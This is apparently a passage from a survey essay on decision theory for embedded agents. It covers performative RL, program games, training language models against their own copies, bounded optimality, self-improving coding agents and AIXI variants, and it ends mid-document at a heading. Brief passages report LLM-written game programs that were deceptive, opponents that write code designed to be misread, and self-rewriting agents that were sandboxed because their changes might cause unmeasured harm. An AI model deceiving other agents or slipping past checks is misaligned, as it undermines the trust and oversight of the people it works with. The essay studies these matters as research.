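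The usual algorithm is repeated retraining. The developer deploys a policy, observes how the environment has changed, finds the best policy for the changed environment assuming it will not change again, and deploys that. Mandal and colleagues prove that this process converges if the environment reacts smoothly and the objective includes a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. They extend the result to developers who make small improvements instead of fully retraining, and to those who have only a limited sample from the changed environment.

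The penalty weight λ in the main theorem must satisfy

λ > 12 × S^(3/2) × (2εᵣ + 5S × εₚ) / (1 − γ)⁴,

where S is the number of states, γ is the discount factor, and εᵣ and εₚ measure how strongly rewards and transitions react. With 10 states, a discount factor of 0.9, fixed transitions and an εᵣ of only 0.01, λ has to exceed about 76,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a penalty of that size swamps them, and the resulting policy hardly depends on what the actions pay. This is a worst-case condition, so retraining may converge with a much smaller penalty, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

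Convergence also doesn't guarantee a good policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the method to larger problems with a linear structure and bounds the distance between the stable and optimal policies. Such a bound is useful when the environment reacts weakly. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that earlier work all pursued the stable policy, and looks for an algorithm that converges to the optimal one. Finding the optimal policy may be hard in general. In a related kind of game, where one player commits to a policy and the other responds, computing the best commitment is NP-hard.

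Learners can also assign values to whole policies. In the Newcomb game, a developer could deploy "always one" for a week and "always both" for another, record averages of 10 and 5, and keep the better policy. Bell and colleagues cite earlier proofs that learners of this kind converge to the best policy among those they consider. This approach can take a lot of data, because each trial has to last long enough for the environment to react, and for a task like driving a car there are far more than two possible policies. Researchers have begun to train networks that predict a policy's value from its description. This could reduce the number of trials, but Bell and colleagues leave open how practical it will be.

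### Programs that read each other's code

Environments can respond to a policy more directly when the other players can read its source code. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other programs' source code and then chooses an action. In a program equilibrium, no player could gain by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004, though economists had considered such games since the 1980s.

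In the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose both players submit CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Both get 3. A player who switches to any other program makes CliqueBot defect and gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even when the game is played only once, which it cannot be when the players choose actions instead of programs.

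CliqueBot is fragile, because a single extra space in the other program makes it defect. A FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, ensures that under suitable conditions two FairBots each find such a proof and cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a version that needs no proofs. With a small probability ε it cooperates immediately, and otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move.

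When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of them cooperates at once, and every program above it copies that choice. If ε is 5%, the chain contains 20 programs on average. A program that always defects against this one earns 1 + 4ε, or 1.2, whereas a program that cooperates earns 3. With three players, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, or 1.9 in this example, so the number of simulations can grow without limit.

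These programs also belong to different levels of Wyeth's ladder. CliqueBot may defect against a program that behaves identically but has different text, so choosing a program to play against it requires agent theory. The simulating program responds only to behaviour, so policy theory is enough. Program games also have many equilibria. Suitable programs can sustain any achievable combination of payoffs that gives each player at least what they could guarantee alone, a result known as a "folk theorem". Mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium too, and the theory doesn't determine which equilibrium players will reach.

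Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) apply a similar idea to learning in *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*. Their environments can simulate the agent and base its rewards on what it would have done in other circumstances. They argue that an agent must reflect on its own behaviour to do well across many such environments, and released a software library for testing this.

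Language models have made program games easier to study because they can write and interpret programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well leading models predict and classify the strategies of programs, then had models submit programs to play against each other. In the repeated games, models revised their programs between rounds. The study also compared how well the programs would spread in an evolving population. Readable code made cooperation possible, and some programs did cooperate, but others maximised their own payoff or were deceptive.

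Nobody can read a neural network's strategy from its parameters the way they can read a short program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters, which read a description of the opponent's policy and respond to it. This approach lacks the guarantees of exact proof or simulation, because an interpreter can misread a program, and an opponent may deliberately write one that is easy to misread.

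### Training a language model against its copies

Copies of a language model can affect each other's rewards even if they never see each other's code. In 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* trained Kimi K2.6, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, on 32 versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Each prompt told the model that the other player was another instance with the same weights. In the simplest version, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

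The experimenters sampled 16 attempts at a time, graded each one by its average score against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group average. Suppose eight attempts cooperate and eight defect. Each cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors and averages −0.07. Each defector meets eight cooperators and seven defectors and averages 1.07. The group average is 0.5, so training makes defection more likely, as it does with any other mixture.

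For the model as a whole this is a loss. If it cooperates with probability p and each copy samples its answer independently, its expected score is

p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × (−1) + (1 − p)p × 2 = p.

Always cooperating earns 1, while always defecting, the only ratifiable policy, earns 0. In another group of prompts, a lone defector got 10 instead of 2. The expected score from cooperating with probability p is then 9p − 8p², so the best policy is to cooperate about 56% of the time, which earns about 2.5 on average. Training pushed towards defection in both groups.

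Training had converged by step 70. In one prompt, the model and its copy each had a market stall and had to choose whether to hold or slash their prices. In the published samples, the model held its price at steps 1 and 35, reasoning that its copy would choose the same. At step 70 it slashed its price, reasoning that this paid more whatever the copy did.

Its answers to abstract questions also changed after training. It became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. Before training, when it didn't name CDT, it mostly favoured FDT or UDT. It now said 18 times out of 20 that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, compared with none before. But it still never said yes when asked whether LessWrong, a forum whose members mostly favour cooperation, recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma.

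The experimenters chose this setup to produce the effect with few resources, and think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on such direct copies of the dilemma. They expect the pressure towards CDT to be weaker and noisier in ordinary training with several agents, though there may be much more of that training. They don't know how large the effect would be, or how easily other training could override it.

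### What language models answer

Researchers more often ask models about Newcomb-like problems than train models on them. The main test is DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 capability questions, which have correct answers, and 130 attitude questions, which don't. A capability question may ask what CDT recommends in some situation, while an attitude question asks what the model itself would recommend. Random guessing scores 40% on the capability questions.

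The 2024 study found that models with higher capability scores also agreed more with EDT. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reports the same pattern among newer Claude models. Both scores also rose when a model used more computation to answer. Capability scores are now close to the maximum, and *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 answered 98% of the questions correctly.

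A model that often agrees with EDT may be following FDT instead, because the two theories give the same answer to most of the questions. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT gave the same answer, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT gave the same answer as CDT and a different one from EDT, and it chose the FDT answer 10 times.

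In one of those cases, a form of blackmail, Mythos 5 refused to pay. A perfect predictor may send an agent a letter asking for $100 million. It sends the letter if and only if exactly one of two things is true: a scandal that will cost the agent $150 million is coming, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. An evidential agent pays when it gets the letter, because paying is good evidence that there is no scandal. If the chance of a scandal is 1%, an agent with a policy of paying gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, and loses an average of 0.99 × $100 million + 0.01 × $150 million, or $100.5 million, while an agent with a policy of refusing loses an average of only $1.5 million.

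The transcript also shows a weakness of the test, because the model may have been reporting a view from its training data. It identified the problem as one from Yudkowsky and Soares's work on FDT, recalled that they recommend refusing, and inferred that this was the expected answer. The sample of 12 is small, and Anthropic had no expert judgements of what FDT recommends on each question.

Some of the attitude questions also measure other things. A comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of an earlier Claude model, cites a question about whether an assistant must warn a programmer after noticing that a program will learn to behave more like a causal agent than an evidential one. Opus 4.7 answered no in all four trials. This counts as a CDT answer, but someone who favours EDT could also think a warning unnecessary. Simpler surveys provide even weaker evidence. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking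 thirder*, an informal comparison from 2026, found that all the major models chose one box when asked about Newcomb's problem, but they may have learned this answer from people who write about decision theory online.

None of these questions involves an actual predictor. The model gets no money whichever choice it recommends, and a model that recommends one box might act differently in a long task where nobody mentions Newcomb. The Kimi experiment comes closer to measuring behaviour, because each choice determined how training changed the model. It also shows that reward can push behaviour in the opposite direction to the trend in DTBench answers.

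### How much policy theory this work uses

Much of this work supports Wyeth's claim about applications. Q-learning and repeated retraining are methods from action theory, and they fall short in these environments because they treat the environment as fixed while looking for an improvement. The language-model tests measure opinions about policy theories, and nobody used such a theory to build the models. The infra-Bayesian program described earlier ranks policies, but only in single-step problems. Aryal and colleagues cite the failure of ordinary learners in such environments as a reason to evaluate policies more directly.

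The evidence supports Wyeth's explanation less well. He argues that the relevant problems are rare without simple, perfectly cloned programs, but drivers can learn from experience to take advantage of cautious cars without having a copy of the software. Exact copies are also common now, because a company can run the same language model many times at once. The copies don't always give the same answer, but they share a policy, and a change to the model affects them all.

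Searching for a performatively optimal policy is policy theory by Wyeth's definition, since it ranks policies by everything they affect. It doesn't require FDT or UDT, because the developer chooses the policy before the environment reacts, and the effects are ordinary causal ones. Even the twin prisoner's dilemma is simple for the developer, because setting the model's weights sets every copy's behaviour. In the version where a lone defector gets 2, a developer who compared whole models by average score, rather than single attempts within one model, would prefer the model that always cooperates.

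## Theories of the best whole agent

A developer who compares language models by their average scores may ignore how long each one takes to answer and what it costs to run. At the lowest of Wyeth's levels, both matter, as does the risk of damage or tampering if the environment can affect the hardware.

### The best program for a given machine

The main formal standard at this level is bounded optimality. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define it with four ingredients:

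- A program, l, receives each observation and can store information in memory.
- A machine, M, runs the program one clock tick at a time. At each tick it updates the memory and outputs an action, which may be to do nothing yet.
- A set of environments, each with a probability p(E), represents what the program might face.
- A utility function, U, scores the whole history of an environment.

The value of a program and the best program are then

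V(l, M) = Σ p(E) × U(history of E when l runs on M), summed over environments E

best program = arg max of V(l, M) over every program l that M can run.

Russell and Subramanian turned to this standard because agents either could not meet the older ones or gained little by doing so. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every instant, but choosing takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments. A calculatively rational program eventually finds the action that would have been best when it started, though in chess it may take 10^50 times too long. Others proposed choosing the best amount of thought before each action, but working out how much to think also takes time and is often harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian's standard compares whole programs, so it counts the time spent on all of this thinking.

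Some program always meets the new standard, because only finitely many different programs can fit in a machine's finite memory. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^(2^26) programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them has the best expected score against a given group of grandmasters under tournament rules, though nobody knows which.

Which program is best can depend on the machine that runs it. Suppose an answer is worth nothing after a one-second deadline. On one machine, an exact program takes two seconds to give an answer worth 0.9, and a rough program takes half a second to give an answer worth 0.6. The rough program is better on that machine, but the exact program would be better on a machine three times as fast.

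| Program | Time on the original machine | Value | Time on a machine twice as fast | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2 seconds | 0 | 1 second | 0.9 |
| Rough | 0.5 seconds | 0.6 | 0.25 seconds | 0.6 |

On the faster machine the exact program finishes just in time, so the ranking reverses. Russell and Subramanian prove that with a known deadline and a fixed set of procedures like these, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If there is instead a fixed penalty for each second, the best program is the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the time penalty.

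When the deadline is uncertain, running programs in sequence can be better than running one alone. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next four seconds, and the agent learns of it only when it arrives. On the original machine, the rough program alone has an expected value of 0.875 × 0.6 = 0.525, and the exact one alone has 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Running the rough program first, and then the exact one if there is time, gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.375 × 0.9, or about 0.64. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that has to read each postcode before the next letter arrives. At the best arrival rate, a well-chosen sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

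Limits on the machine can also change what counts as a good strategy. If players with unlimited computation repeat the prisoner's dilemma a fixed number of times, defection is the only equilibrium. But Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman showing that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists when the players are simple machines whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

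Bounded optimality is closer to policy-ranking than it first appears. The machine outputs something at every tick, even if only "nothing yet", so a fast program and a slow one produce different outputs at the one-second mark. If a policy specifies timing, the two programs carry out different policies. The theorist chooses the best policy among those the machine can produce. The environment responds only to outputs, so the model excludes a device that reacts to the processor's temperature.

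### From a separate agent to one the world computes

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes the remaining separation between agent and world in stages. It starts with the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, the weighted average of a policy's reward across all computable environments. AIXI scores highest on this measure, but an agent built this way would compute forever and never act.

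Their first change merges this measure with bounded optimality. The designer chooses among programs that stay within fixed limits on memory and on computing steps per interaction. At each step the program outputs an action and the code it will run next. The new code may be the old code with the latest observation written into it, which is how the agent remembers. The best program outputs good actions and good future versions of itself. No algorithm can find this program in general, but a computer could run it.

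Next, they let the environment rewrite the agent. The agent proposes its next program and the environment returns the one that will run, which may be the proposal or something quite different. The agent no longer needs separate channels for actions and observations, because the environment can read and write its memory directly. Such an agent can in principle predict that its owners will install more efficient code. AIXI can't, and neither can the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that rewrites itself when it can prove the change is an improvement. At this stage an idealised outside device still runs the agent's code and returns the results at once.

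In the last stage the environment computes the agent too. The final definition is

best π₁ = arg max of V(π₁) over strings π₁ of at most B bits

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ given π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ × u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)], summed over πₜ.

The symbols have these meanings:

- π₁ is the agent's initial state, a string of bits that the designer writes.
- B is the largest number of bits the designer is prepared to write. Without this limit, the best string might be infinitely long.
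- πₜ is the agent's state at step t, which the world has computed from what came before. After the first step it may exceed B bits.
- ρ is the probability of each next state. It represents the designer's best model of the universe, including the physics of the agent's own hardware.
- u is the utility of the history so far, from 0 to 1.
- γₜ is the weight on step t, and the weights for all steps add up to 1.
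- V is the expected weighted utility from that point on.

Orseau and Ring's equation has a single maximum, over the agent's initial bits, whereas AIXI's has one for every future action. Everything after the initial bits is an average over what the world might do. Orseau and Ring conclude that only whoever writes the initial program makes a genuine choice, and add that programmers are also part of the world. The equation also drops the limit on computing steps, since the world determines how much computing the agent gets, so an agent may benefit from improving its hardware.

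Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. Each cell's next state depends only on its present state and those of its eight neighbours. The designer chooses the states of a square of B cells, and the cells around it may start in any state. The square includes a pattern they call the agent's "heart". The utility is 1 at each step while the heart survives and 0 once it has gone. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may enter the square and destroy the heart.

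The best initial square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average. If gliders have a 1% chance of destroying a bare heart at each step, it lasts about 100 steps on average. A surrounding structure that stops nine in ten fatal gliders would extend that to about 1,000. With enough cells, the best design might learn where gliders come from and move out of their way. It doesn't have to represent the goal of survival, because the utility function is part of the designer's calculation. The agent may also drift away from its original cells, so the boundary between it and its surroundings can soon disappear.

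### Why no agent does best everywhere

When the environment contains the agent's code, no reinforcement-learning agent can do as well in the long run as every other agent in every environment. For any agent π, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that gives π a reward of 0 at every step and every other agent a reward of 1. The gap in average reward stays at 1 no matter how long π learns.

An environment that responds only to actions couldn't do this, because it would have to treat programs with the same outputs alike. Here, adding one redundant instruction to π could be enough to avoid the punishment.

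The argument rules out an agent that is best in every environment, but a designer can still look for the best agent on average. If the hostile environment has a probability of 1%, it can lower π's expected average reward by at most 0.01. A prior that favours short descriptions would usually give this environment far less weight than that, because its description has to identify π. An environment that punishes a broad class of agents, such as all programs longer than 1,000 bits, is much simpler to describe, so the same prior would usually give it more weight.

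### Reasoning from inside the world

Orseau and Ring's equation helps someone choose an agent, but it doesn't specify how the agent should reason. Demski and Garrabrant survey the problems the agent would face. They contrast their video-game player, Alexei, with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to improve. Emmy has no well-defined inputs and outputs. She is smaller than her world, can think about and alter herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as her surroundings. From these features, Demski and Garrabrant derive four overlapping groups of problems: decision theory, world-models, delegation and subsystems.

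One decision-theory problem is a surprisingly hard choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. An agent that knows its own source code looks for proofs about what each choice yields. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If a proof of P existed, the agent would find it and take the $5, making the first half of P true. The second half would also be true, because in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever follows. The agent's logical system can therefore prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P itself. With enough time to search, the agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

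One reader of the online edition of Demski and Garrabrant's survey objected that an agent inside the world could never be certain of its own source code. The survey's partial answer is that an agent 95% sure of its situation can make the same mistake within that 95%. An agent that occasionally acts at random gets real experience of taking each bill, but this method fails when others predict the agent's behaviour. A random theft by a guard may succeed because no interviewer could have foreseen it, but a good judge of character would never hire a habitual thief as a guard. The self-driving car trial discussed earlier was misleading for the same reason.

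World-models are a problem because Emmy can't store a complete description of a world that contains her, so the true world is not among her hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that AIXI has a similar problem, since a world containing a second AIXI falls outside the first one's hypotheses. Bayesian learning still limits how much worse a learner predicts than any hypothesis it considers. If a hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/1,024, the learner's total prediction loss exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most 10 bits. But the learner's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and it may be badly wrong about causes.

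Emmy faces the problem of delegation when she builds a more capable successor, or improves herself, and has to ensure that the result still serves her goals. Problems with subsystems arise when she gives part of herself a subgoal, such as making money, and that part pursues it at the expense of everything else.

Demski and Garrabrant object that Orseau and Ring define intelligence by imagining "a sort of super-intelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside". This definition avoids the $5 problem because Orseau and Ring calculate the value of every possible agent and pick the best one, which deals with self-reference only as far as doing so increases its value. An engineer testing programs in a closed simulation is in roughly the same position as the outside designer. But Emmy, like an engineer whose own future depends on what the program does, has to reason from inside, and the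 equation doesn't solve that problem.

### Objections to ranking whole agents

A new processor can overturn the ranking, as it did in the two-program example. Russell and Subramanian offer a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. In its average-case form, a program l meets the standard on machine M if there is some constant k for which

V(l, kM) ≥ V(l′, M) for every program l′,

where kM is M running k times as fast. The exact program passes on both machines in the example, with k = 2 on the slower and k = 1 on the faster. The rough one passes only on the slower machine, because no increase in speed makes its answer worth more than 0.6. The looser standard therefore picks out the program that remains a reasonable choice as hardware improves.

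Deadlines needn't be a serious obstacle either. Russell and Subramanian describe a universal program that runs, in turn, programs designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on. Suppose the ideal program would answer after three seconds. To match that answer, the universal program has to finish its four-second program, which it does at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 seconds after starting. A machine four times as fast gets there within 1.75 seconds. A fourfold increase in speed is always enough if each program in the sequence is the best one for its deadline.

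A designer can also learn some of the details. If each learned procedure is within 0.01 of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is within 0.01 of the truth, the program built from them falls short of the best program by at most 0.03.

These replies cover speed and timing, but not a program written for the wrong operating system. Wyeth expects the best agent for the Game of Life to look totally different from the best one elsewhere. This dependence on the machine matters more to someone seeking a general theory than to an engineer who knows which machine the program will run on.

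Wyeth's flood example raises a different worry, that the best thing to build may not be intelligent. Suppose a boat is worth 1 in a flood and 0 otherwise, while a general-purpose robot is worth 0.7 whatever happens. The boat is the better choice if the probability of a flood exceeds 70%. Intelligence becomes more valuable as the range of likely situations widens. Russell and Subramanian accept from the outset that the best agent may not be intelligent. They define an agent as any physical thing that people choose to describe in terms of its perceptions and actions, and they care first about "what it does, not necessarily what it thinks".

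This is a good answer for a designer, but a weaker one for Orseau and Ring, who present their equation as a definition of intelligence. If a thick wall were the best protection for a heart pattern, the definition would count the wall as intelligent. To avoid that, the range of environments has to be wide enough for learning to be useful.

Wyeth also objects that advice about the best possible program is of little use to people because they can't rewrite their own brains. Though this is true of brains, people do choose procedures for organisations, and can take into account how long a procedure takes and how often busy staff will misapply it. Russell and Subramanian cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's discussion of how a philosophy department selects PhD students and, like him, conclude that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

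### Searching for better agents

Wyeth wrote in February 2025 that general theories such as Orseau and Ring's did not seem to have inspired any algorithms. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) is now a partial exception. Like Orseau and Ring's work, which it cites, it treats the agent as a small machine that its environment simulates, with the Game of Life as an example, but it adds the problem of learning with limited capacity. Its measure, interactivity, is the complexity of the agent's future behaviour minus the complexity that remains once its past is known. In practice, the paper compares the prediction errors of a frozen predictor with those of one that keeps learning. An agent that stops learning scores zero, so it has a reason to keep adapting.

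They turned this measure into a reinforcement-learning algorithm and tested it on agents that observed only their own actions. Deep linear networks sustained their scores, and larger ones did better, while standard nonlinear networks collapsed. The algorithm comes from a theory of embedded agents, but it trains a policy inside a fixed design and does not search for the best whole agent.

Evolutionary algorithms come closer to that search. An engineer can generate many designs for a robot's body and controller, test them in a physics simulator, and copy the best with random changes. Wyeth regards this as an approximation to agent theory in which the simulator restricts the environments to ones like ours. But no simulator matches reality exactly, so a robot that has evolved to exploit the simulator's version of friction may fall over on a real floor. Wyeth judged that these methods had fallen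 well behind the state of the art.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of the randomness with a language model. The system searches over coding agents, each made up of a language model and the code that gives it tools and a way of working. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, that code is the program, the language model is part of the machine, and the environments are software tasks with a time limit. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs a proof before it makes a change. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice, so they test each change instead.

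The search starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round the system selects an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The selected agent examines the records of its test runs, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Weak agents stay in the archive too, because a later improvement may build on them. Twice in the main run, an ancestor of the best final agent scored worse than its parent.

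After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. Choosing the winner on a small sample therefore exaggerated the gain by nearly half. The SWE-bench result may also be too high, because it comes from tasks used in the search.

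Tests outside the search are more convincing. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. The agent that evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%. Zhang and colleagues also changed the language model inside the agents, which tests how far the best program depends on the machine.

| Language model | Original agent on SWE-bench | Evolved agent on SWE-bench |
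|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The evolved agent won with all three models, but its lead varied from 10 to about 40 percentage points. With the original code, the newer Claude model did no better than the older one, so in this test the surrounding program mattered a great deal. Unlike the original, the evolved agent could edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and it made several attempts at a task and chose the best one.

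In one comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon slowed. In another, the system kept only the latest version, and one bad change made later improvements harder. The search can still favour changes that cause harm the tests don't measure. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this, and ran every agent in isolation with a time limit.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other systems that vary the method. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task.

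These results partly revise Wyeth's judgement. The best evolved agent roughly matched the best reproducible open-source agent on SWE-bench and far surpassed Aider, a hand-developed coding agent, on Polyglot. It remained behind the best closed systems of the time, and a single SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Search over agents can therefore compete with hand design for the code around a language model. The model itself came from gradient-based training and stayed fixed throughout, and Zhang and colleagues left the search for better models to future work.

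## Extending an action theory to embedded agents

Searching over whole agents can produce better programs without explaining how an agent inside the world should reason. Wyeth looks for that explanation by starting from AIXI and correcting its assumptions one at a time. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) asks how an embedded agent with unlimited computing power should act.

### Overheating and radiation

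Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, uses the Heating Up game to illustrate the problem. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, for a reward of 1, or crack the box open and take all ten, for a reward of 10. Cracking the box requires reversing a hash, a very long calculation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. The agent's temperature depends on how much it computes, but AIXI's environment programs receive only its actions, so they cannot represent this dependence.

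Wyeth thinks the example is weak. No machine can run AIXI, so the player must be an approximation. If the program controls which calculations its hardware runs, starting one is an action like any other, and the program can learn from experience that long calculations produce heat. If h is the chance of overheating, cracking the box is worth 10 × (1 − h), so the program should try it whenever h is below 90%. A program that doesn't control its own computation can still learn to predict that it will overheat, but Wyeth considers the game somewhat unfair to it.

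In Wyeth's improved version, the heat interferes with the agent's actions. Samuel Alexander suggested a simpler case, a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. Suppose the robot can sweep the corridor for a reward of 2 or enter a contaminated room. Inside, sealing a leak earns 10 and opening a valve costs 20. Radiation swaps the two actions half the time, so entering is really worth

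0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5.

AIXI plans to seal the leak once it is inside. It values the room at 10, the larger of 10 and −20, so it goes in. After 100 visits it has lost about 500, but it still values the room at 10.

More experience doesn't help, because AIXI has made no error that it could detect. Its record shows that it sealed the leak about 50 times, earning 10 each time, and opened the valve about 50 times, losing 20 each time. AIXI perfectly predicts its percepts (observations and rewards) from the actions in its record, but none of its hypotheses assigns a probability to the actions themselves. Repeatedly opening a valve it meant to leave shut is therefore not evidence for or against any hypothesis, and AIXI again assumes that it will act as planned next time.

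### Recalculating what the agent meant to do

In Wyeth and Hutter's first repair, which Wyeth now calls hardened AIXI, the agent works out at every step which actions it would have chosen given its past percepts, and puts those in its record in place of the actions that occurred. The robot's record then shows that it chose to seal the leak 100 times, earning 10 on about half the occasions and losing 20 on the rest. AIXI can now learn the radiation's effect in the usual way, as part of the environment, so the robot values the room at −5 and sweeps the corridor. If the corruption follows a computable rule, hardened AIXI does as well as ordinary AIXI would in a world where that rule was part of the environment.

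The repair takes a lot of computation, since the agent has to recalculate all its past decisions at each step. It also works only if the recalculated decisions match the ones the agent made. A physical machine runs an approximation that may improve over time, so it could mistake its own earlier, cruder decisions for tampering. Hardened AIXI still doesn't predict its own actions, and it learns about its physical side only when something interferes with its performance.

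### Predicting actions and percepts together

A more direct approach is to apply Solomonoff's predictor to the whole history, actions included. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It differs from AIXI in how it weights hypotheses:

AIXI: weight ∝ prior × P(percepts if these actions)

Joint AIXI: weight ∝ prior × P(actions and percepts).

Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely and agree about every percept, but one gave the agent's latest action a probability of 90% and the other gave it 10%. After the action, AIXI still considers them equally likely, but Joint AIXI gives the first a weight of 90%. Joint AIXI therefore treats its own action as evidence about the world, much like the action-evidential agent described earlier.

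This change makes learning harder because AIXI's hypotheses are programs and AIXI is uncomputable, so no hypothesis describes the process that produces its actions. Since they have no guarantee about how the actions are chosen, Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst case, in which an adversary picks them.

Wyeth and Hutter then consider one of the simplest possible environments, where each action is one bit and the percept repeats it. AIXI's mixture learns this easily. If a 10-bit program describes the copying rule, the total probability the mixture gives the correct percepts never falls below 2^(−10), however long the history. For joint AIXI, they prove that some sequence of actions makes this total probability fall to zero. On that sequence, the predictor never reliably assigns high probability to the next percept repeating the latest action.

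Rescaling Solomonoff's probabilities recovers part of the result. His probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop printing. Rescaling makes them add up to 1, so 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.75 and 0.25. The rescaled predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment, even when an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the bad sequence itself, so the negative theorem doesn't prove that the agent fails in practice.

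Joint AIXI would not save the robot anyway. It still plans many steps ahead and takes the best action at each later step, so it also values the contaminated room at 10.

### The grain-of-truth problem and reflective oracles

A Bayesian learner's predictions are sure to become accurate if the true process is among its hypotheses. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth, after work by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer in 1993. The condition is difficult to satisfy for an agent that predicts itself or encounters others like it. Adding AIXI to the list of hypotheses produces a new agent that plans over the longer list and may again be harder to compute than anything on it.

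Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, resolve this circularity. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions such as "does this program print 1 with a probability above one half?", even when the program itself consults the oracle. A program could ask this question about itself and print 1 only if the answer is no. Either fixed answer would then be wrong, because the program would never print 1 after a yes and would always print 1 after a no. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering yes or no with equal probability. The program then prints 1 with a probability of exactly one half, which is the borderline case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

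An agent that uses the oracle to choose at random between equally good actions can then be a program with access to the oracle. Its hypotheses are also programs with access to the oracle, so the agent is one of its own hypotheses. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor, builds on an oracle that an ordinary program can approximate with guesses that eventually settle on the right answers. But nobody can tell in advance how long that will take. There are many reflective oracles, and the choice between them could affect how agents behave towards each other.

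### Choosing only the next action

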